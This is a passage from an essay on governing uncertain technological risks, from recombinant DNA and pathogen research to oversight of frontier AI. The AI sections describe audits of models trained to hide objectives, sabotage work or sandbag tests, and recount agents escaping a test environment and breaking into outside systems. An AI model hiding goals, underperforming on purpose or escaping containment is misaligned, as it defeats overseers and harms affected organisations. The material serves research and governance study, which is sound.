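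1. Several different theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

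Three arguments are safer than one, but these share authors and some of their physics, so a single mistake could undermine all three, just as several reviewers with the same blind spot can miss the same error.

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk and objects that the chance that such a number is wrong is far greater than the number itself.

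Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk would have to be to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people in return for the LHC's discoveries, the risk of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the risk of disaster given a flawed argument must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it would be overconfident to assume a figure that low without an argument, and they wanted people from outside physics to join the review, but CERN went ahead without this. A physicist could reply that the risk is below 0.15 per cent even if the detailed argument fails, because the long survival of planets and stars is some evidence of safety.

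### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar decision in the early 1970s, when they learned to insert genes from one species into another. One planned experiment would have given *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread cancer, or had a calculation like Bethe's to settle the question.

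Paul Berg, who had planned that experiment, joined ten colleagues in July 1974 in asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying kinds of work. Researchers generally complied. The following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding.

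The precautions did not require anyone to know how dangerous a particular experiment was. Some were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. Others were biological, such as breeding strains of *E. coli* that would die if they escaped because they needed chemicals available only in a laboratory. Much like Ashby's tortoise shell, one measure protected against many different dangers.

The delay also gave scientists time to test the danger. In 1979, NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the rules in stages and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

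The moratorium caused little disruption because it was short and nobody yet depended on the technology. It also worked without police enforcement, since few laboratories could do the experiments and most of them relied on public money. Parson places dangerous research among the risks that people understand poorly but can control easily. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he adds that the reviews may have been ceremonial rather than a real test of the danger, in which case the decision to proceed was a gamble that happened to turn out well. The mouse experiments are evidence against that interpretation for recombinant DNA, although they tested only one of the feared accidents.

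### Pauses on pathogen research

In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and the United States altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations public health officials should watch for, but a laboratory leak might have started a pandemic.

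Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox, the United States stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It lifted the funding pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals individually.

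Some laboratories modify flu viruses to make them more transmissible, and experts have calculated very different risks of this research starting a pandemic. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate that each laboratory doing this research had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led a Dutch team doing the research, replied that with his laboratory's safeguards, a pandemic would start there less than once in 33 billion years.

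Laboratories differ, and the records that Lipsitch and Inglesby used came from places with weaker precautions. But Ord and colleagues distrust figures like Fouchier's. Even if there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance that he was wrong and the lower of the other two estimates was right, the risk would be 1 in 10 million a year, about 3,300 times his figure. He multiplied the failure rates of several safeguards, so anything that could defeat them together, such as a worker hiding an accident, would make his figure far too low.

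In May 2024, the White House announced a broader policy on dangerous pathogen research, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research until they had done so. They missed the deadline. A funding pause can affect only research that the government pays for, and its effect depends on whether officials define "dangerous" narrowly enough to spare ordinary vaccine work but broadly enough to cover the experiments the pause is meant to stop.

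### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would have the opposite version of each. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA, and some biologists hoped to build a whole cell.

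In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards a mirror-image bacterium, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror-image infection. Viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect mirror-image ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The scientists feared that mirror-image bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. They thought building one would take at least ten years.

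Scientists and officials met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the warning, and a bioethics committee of the United Nations agency UNESCO recommended a worldwide moratorium, but neither the meetings nor the recommendation binds laboratories. Some chemists also worried that broad restrictions would stop research on individual mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce and might make long-lasting drugs, though the 38 scientists had not asked for restrictions on such molecules.

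Much of the danger is still uncertain. Mirror-image bacteria might starve, for instance, because they could not use many natural nutrients. Researchers can investigate some of these questions safely by exposing immune cells to mirror-image proteins, but they cannot test a complete organism without making one. The case for waiting is strong even if harm is unlikely, because no industry depends on mirror-image cells, a moratorium can be lifted at any time, and an escaped organism might be impossible to eradicate.

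### The vulnerable world argument

These pauses relied on a few laboratories cooperating. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if a technology was just as destructive but almost anyone could use it. His argument has five steps:

1. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been useful or a mixture of good and bad. A "black ball" would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and there may be some in the urn.
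2. People cannot put a ball back. Once they know how to make something, the knowledge tends to spread.
3. The world has limited means of preventing crimes before they happen and no reliable way to make all countries cooperate. It also contains people with every kind of motive, including a few who would destroy everything if they could.
4. In such a world, a black ball would almost certainly lead to catastrophe.
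5. Nobody can stop all technological development or reform everyone's motives. Protection against every kind of black ball would therefore take extremely effective policing within countries and strong government above them.

Bostrom's main example for the first step is an alternative history in which people can make a nuclear bomb from simple household materials. Physicists in the 1930s did not know in advance that making a bomb would be so hard. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but this is weak evidence that the urn contains none, for the same reason that 24 safe shuttle flights were weak evidence that the next would be safe.

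The fourth step is convincing if the technology is that easy to use. If one person in 10 million wanted to destroy civilisation, there would be about 800 such people among 8 billion. If each had a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them failed would be about 0.03 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the police would have to stop about 790 of the 800 before they acted. Ordinary policing falls far short of that, so Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device that records them continuously and computers alert officials to suspicious behaviour.

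The fifth step is weaker. The biologists of 1974 stopped one line of research long enough to examine it, even though nobody can stop all technology. Such restraint might keep some black balls in the urn if somebody recognises them early and the work needs rare skills or equipment. Bostrom also supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but doubts that this would be enough on its own.

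The strongest objection is that a government able to watch everyone could become a permanent tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that past totalitarian states were vulnerable partly because their people could see that life was better elsewhere, and that people under a world government could make no such comparison. Bostrom accepts that this danger is serious. He presents his argument as a reason to favour such powers, but one that other considerations might outweigh, and does not call for a global surveillance state now.

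Global surveillance that cut the chance of catastrophe this century from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would do more harm than good if it had more than a 9 per cent chance of causing an equally bad tyranny. Nobody knows any of these probabilities. Ord and colleagues' formula applies here too, because the case for giving a government irreversible power may also be flawed.

Surveillance would also be of little use against a danger that nobody had recognised. Bostrom includes technologies with hidden risks among his black balls, and mentions Castle Bravo and the fear of igniting the atmosphere. A world government that watched everyone at Los Alamos in 1954 would still not have learned how lithium-7 would react.

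## Oversight and understanding of frontier AI

A few companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Engineers choose the data and design the training process, which then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's answers. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, and no blueprint shows how it works, so its builders often learn what it can do only by trying it.

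Outsiders know even less. As Barkett and colleagues point out, people learn to evaluate frontier models mainly by building them, so the expertise is concentrated in the companies. A regulator would have to rely on developers much as the FAA relied on Boeing.

The models also change faster than anyone can review them. If a thorough review takes 12 weeks and a company replaces its model every six, each report describes a model two versions out of date. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. Airliners became safe partly because each new one resembled the last, but a frontier model's record is a poorer guide to its successor. When the UN (2026) released the first report of its scientific panel on AI in July, the panel warned of a problem close to Collingridge's dilemma: governments need scientific evidence to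 make good decisions, but may get clear evidence only after the chance to use it has passed.

### A search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. To test how well people can find a flaw in a model without knowing what it is, they deliberately trained one into a language model and asked four teams of researchers to find it.

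Companies often train a language model with a second program, called a reward model, that scores its answers. In one study, researchers trained a language model on invented documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general tendency to seek high scores and not just a list of habits. Afterward, they trained it not to admit this tendency when asked.

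Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break down the activity inside a model into features people can label. The fourth team could only send messages and read the replies, as a customer can, and did not find the objective. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite this result as evidence that access matters.

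Four teams are too few for firm conclusions. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance it would be the team without access. The other three teams had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show how much interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, helped them. A team that finds many documents about biased reward models in the training data may not need to look inside the model.

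### Later audits

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the tools separately and on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, using every combination of two training methods and two ways of teaching the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI model acting as auditor investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

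| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many suggested openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model. The last one adjusts the model internally and hindered auditing, because the adjusted models often produced descriptions of faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. Across all the internal tools, the success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models but fell by nearly four percentage points on the models with the more effective training against confession.

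Some internal tools helped the auditor find particular behaviours. One model had a hidden bias against regulating AI, which the auditor found in one of 16 investigations using chat alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder. But two of the outside tools raised the count to 15.

These results partly reflect the auditor's skill. In one case, a model faked its solutions to programming problems, and a sparse autoencoder picked out features in it related to programming contests. The auditor detected something odd but kept asking general questions about code and missed the behaviour. An experienced person might have done better.

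In a second experiment, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two sound ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve this about 3 per cent of the time. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage, but its overall reports on the other two left this out, much as warnings about the shuttle failed to reach senior managers at NASA.

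The researchers had not trained these saboteurs to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game organised by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the people who prepared the models were trying to fool the auditors, and the auditors did much worse. They were asked which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. They classified one correctly, and two once they were allowed to retrain the models, when guessing would average two and a half.

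How much access an auditor needs also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained simple neural networks to act as auditors, varying how far inside a model they could see, how many queries they could make, and how large they were. More queries and larger auditors helped more than seeing inside when measuring whether a model treats two groups differently. Seeing one internal layer gave most of the benefit when catching lies by language models. But access to the inside was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the answer to one question as the answer to another. An overseer can therefore sometimes accept more queries in place of deeper access, but not when the developer may be cheating, which is also when the developer has the most reason to refuse that access. The findings on group differences and substituted answers come from very small models, so they may not hold for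 frontier ones.

### The dispute over interpretability

Supporters of interpretability argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model is safe. A model may act differently when the situation looks like a test, in which case no number of ordinary tests will reveal how it acts elsewhere. Its internal activity may be harder to disguise. In the game that Taylor's group ran, a tool that read internal activity correctly flagged one underperforming model that the auditors had missed when they read its answers. But it also raised false alarms about sound models that had been given odd habits as decoys.

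Sceptics doubt that understanding how a model works makes it safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says this benefit is largely untested and asks whether auditors could do the same tasks equally well with other methods. Researchers also measure success in incompatible ways, and an explanation of a model's behaviour may be partial or wrong. The review recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

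These tests may make the tools look more effective than they are. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that auditors in these games look for behaviours that researchers planted with narrow training, and that nobody knows whether the results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training changes a small part of a model, and that this change may be unusually easy to spot. Researchers can also plant only the kinds of behaviour they have thought of, as with faults planted in engineering designs.

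Suppose that one model in 20 has a dangerous hidden flaw, and that a tool raises an alarm for half of the flawed models and a tenth of the rest. After an alarm, the chance that the model is flawed rises from 5 to 21 per cent. After a clean result, it falls only to 2.8 per cent. An alarm from a tool this weak would justify delaying a release while people investigate, but a clean result would be poor grounds for approving one. On present evidence, overseers should give interpretability about this much weight.

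Even a perfect account of a model would leave out part of the system in which it is used. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's costs, which its developers treated as a measure of need. Less was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. An overseer could have found this by asking what the program predicted and how hospitals used the prediction, without examining the program's inner workings.

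### The 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can act, for example by running programs) that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps. According to the UN panel's account, which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

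OpenAI had the authority to stop the tests in May and could easily have done so. It had detected a problem but had not diagnosed it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, adds that the company took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack. Many of them stopped partway through, and outside investigators thought the likely reason was that OpenAI had ended their tests without knowing what the agents were doing. If so, OpenAI stopped those agents' part in the attack without intending to.

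The traffic in May was not necessarily an obvious warning, because a large computer network produces many odd signals and nobody has published how many others the engineers looked into that month. The volume of material is a problem at other companies too. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. One person reading 100 records a day would need almost four years to read them all.

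### What investigators need

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at its offices on seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal's paper reports that they could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Their remit covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' earlier attempts to get out, so it probably excluded the question of why nobody followed up on the traffic in May, which is the most useful one for other companies. About a tenth of the agents' logs no longer existed.

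The investigators also had too much to read and relied on other AI models to analyse the logs. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that this analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Investigators therefore need time and a reliable way to make sense of records, as well as access to them.

Before this investigation began, METR had called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access it thinks investigators need:

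- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce what it did
- complete records of the incident
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data for similar behaviour

In the most thorough investigations, investigators would also retrain the model without parts of its data to learn which parts caused the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts earlier. METR has a stake in the proposal because it does this kind of work, but the public inquiries into the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters needed comparable access to establish what had happened.

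No law forced OpenAI to accept an investigation on these terms. California requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition is too narrow to cover this one. Kahn wants a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. Barkett and colleagues propose a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes independently of the industry and the FAA and publishes its findings in full. They would add a system for reporting mistakes anonymously and without blame, as aviation has. Such a board would have to work quickly to publish its findings before companies replaced the models it was investigating.

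### Who understands, who may stop, and how fast

By December 2026, companies and governments had proposed or adopted several forms of outside oversight. They differ most in who has the power to stop a model.

| Arrangement | Who gains understanding | Who may stop a model | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Six METR staff | The company | Days to notice a problem, longer to publish |
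| Outside assessors at OpenAI | Four organisations | The company | Depends on each assessment |
| White House accord | A company team and an outside auditor | The company and its board | First deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Illinois audit duty | Outside auditors | An audit stops nothing by itself | The interval between audits |
| European Commission | Its staff and the experts it appoints | The Commission, for models sold in Europe | Probably weeks or months |

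An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access like an employee's but answers to someone else. Testers used to get access to a model mostly in the period just before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the company is using it. The risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge by testing the finished model. Apollo sells this kind of service, but the July incident supports its argument, since one of the models involved had not been released.

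Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its models in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk staff. They can publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that METR can tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. Only METR has this much access. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need Anthropic's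 permission to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up. Bank examiners also work for an agency with legal power over the bank, whereas METR's staff can warn and publish, but Anthropic decides how to respond.

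OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic. In November the company signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first round of assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily, and nobody can force it to do more.

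The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a one-page document committing them to four layers of checks. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists these as controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who checks both, and a board committee that reviews the audits and makes the company fix problems. The committee could in principle stop a model, but its members are directors of the company that profits from it. The accord has no formal means of enforcement.

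On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Auditing may therefore start before there are standards to check against. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony. That would go beyond anything the investigators at OpenAI could do, but the commission is looking for unfair or deceptive business practices, not the causes of a failed test.

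Illinois has made outside audits a legal duty for frontier developers. How much the auditors learn still depends on their access, and the Gujarat trial suggests that it also matters who picks and pays them. If auditors find a danger, someone else has to act on it.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the five. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission normally asks for information before it evaluates a model, and it must then justify any order. Its powers over models that a company is only testing internally are also less clear. Control in the July incident depended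 on people who could act within hours, all of whom worked for OpenAI.

### Whether more process means more control

Some critics doubt that additional audits and committees will help. Barkett and colleagues argue that an AI company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster through the normalisation of deviance. Each release that causes no catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve, although the next model may be far more capable. They recommend that companies require fresh evidence for each new model rather than treat an earlier safe release as proof. Under their proposal, safety staff could delay a release without being overruled by managers facing a deadline, and managers would have to answer objections in writing.

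The evidence for this view comes from three famous disasters. The paper acknowledges that they show how such drift works but not how often it leads to an accident. AI companies have also sometimes paused work. Anthropic temporarily paused some training and its riskier evaluations, but only after the incidents of summer 2026 had caused harm, and the company itself decided how long the pause would last.

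Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further and suggests that more regulation may leave organisations with less control over their AI. His argument concerns mainly banks, hospitals and public agencies that use AI, and it has four parts:

1. New rules spread responsibility across legal, compliance, risk and technology departments, until nobody clearly owns a decision.
2. Organisations set up committees and ethics policies to satisfy regulators, but many of these cannot block anything.
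3. Organisations buy their AI from outside suppliers. They remain responsible for the results but cannot see or change how the system works.
4. With so many people involved, the organisation becomes unable to act when something goes wrong.

Suppose a bank needs five departments to agree before it can switch off a faulty lending system, and each has an 80 per cent chance of replying on the first day. The chance that all five reply that day is 33 per cent. If one named officer, equally likely to reply, could switch the system off, the chance would be 80 per cent.

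The paper presents no data and describes its claims as a guide for future research. Its third part is the least convincing as an effect of regulation, because a bank buys AI from a supplier mainly to avoid the cost of building its own. The Gujarat trial, in which tighter rules for auditors reduced pollution, is also evidence against any general rule that stricter oversight weakens control, although chimney smoke is much easier to measure than the behaviour of an AI system.

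Whether Frimpong's hypothesis holds probably depends on what the rules require. A rule that demands another committee may slow organisations down, while one that gives a named person the power to stop a system speeds them up. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for such a person, along with a public summary of who made each decision and whether anyone challenged it. Only an outside supervisor would learn the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object safely. Researchers could test the hypothesis cheaply by running unannounced drills before and after a new rule takes effect and timing how long organisations take to switch off a faulty system.

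Kroll and colleagues share the worry about empty compliance and say that much auditing and documentation of AI has never been shown to reduce risk. But they are more hopeful, because they think AI is not so new that people must reinvent safety, and that the methods that worked in aviation and nuclear power can work here. They recommend senior safety staff with real standing, honest reviews of near misses, and rewards for employees who look for problems. Their argument is convincing for organisations, which fail in familiar ways, but weaker for the models. Engineers using those methods usually start from a description of how each part behaves, and nobody has a complete one for a frontier model.

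### The nuclear analogy

People who want stronger oversight of AI often point to nuclear power and nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some propose an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear materials. Others propose controlling the supply of advanced computer chips, as governments control enriched uranium.

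Critics reply that AI is too different from nuclear technology. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about the danger, and software is hard to detect. A thief can copy a model's weights, unlike uranium. Chips are a better match for uranium because they are physical and few companies can make the most advanced ones.

Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful without a close match, since a failed policy can also be instructive. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the works she reviews attributes this to Soviet suspicion that the plan would preserve America's lead. A country that is ahead in AI should expect the same reaction to a plan that would preserve its lead. Another work models competition between countries and shows that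 spending on safety can increase danger if it encourages them to deploy a technology earlier, much like the overcompensation Sagan described among guards.

The oversight of nuclear power would be hard to copy for frontier AI, although it seems to have made up for weak understanding. Both fields have few developers, but AI developers change their products every few months, and nobody knows what a wide safety margin would be for a model. Switching off a model is at least simpler than cooling a reactor, provided that someone notices the problem in time and the model has not already done harm elsewhere.

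The nearest nuclear equivalent to embedded evaluators is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's peer-review body. Its criticism of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had little effect until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant. The AI evaluator METR can publish its criticisms, which INPO does not do, but no American agency can revoke a frontier model's licence because none issues such licences.
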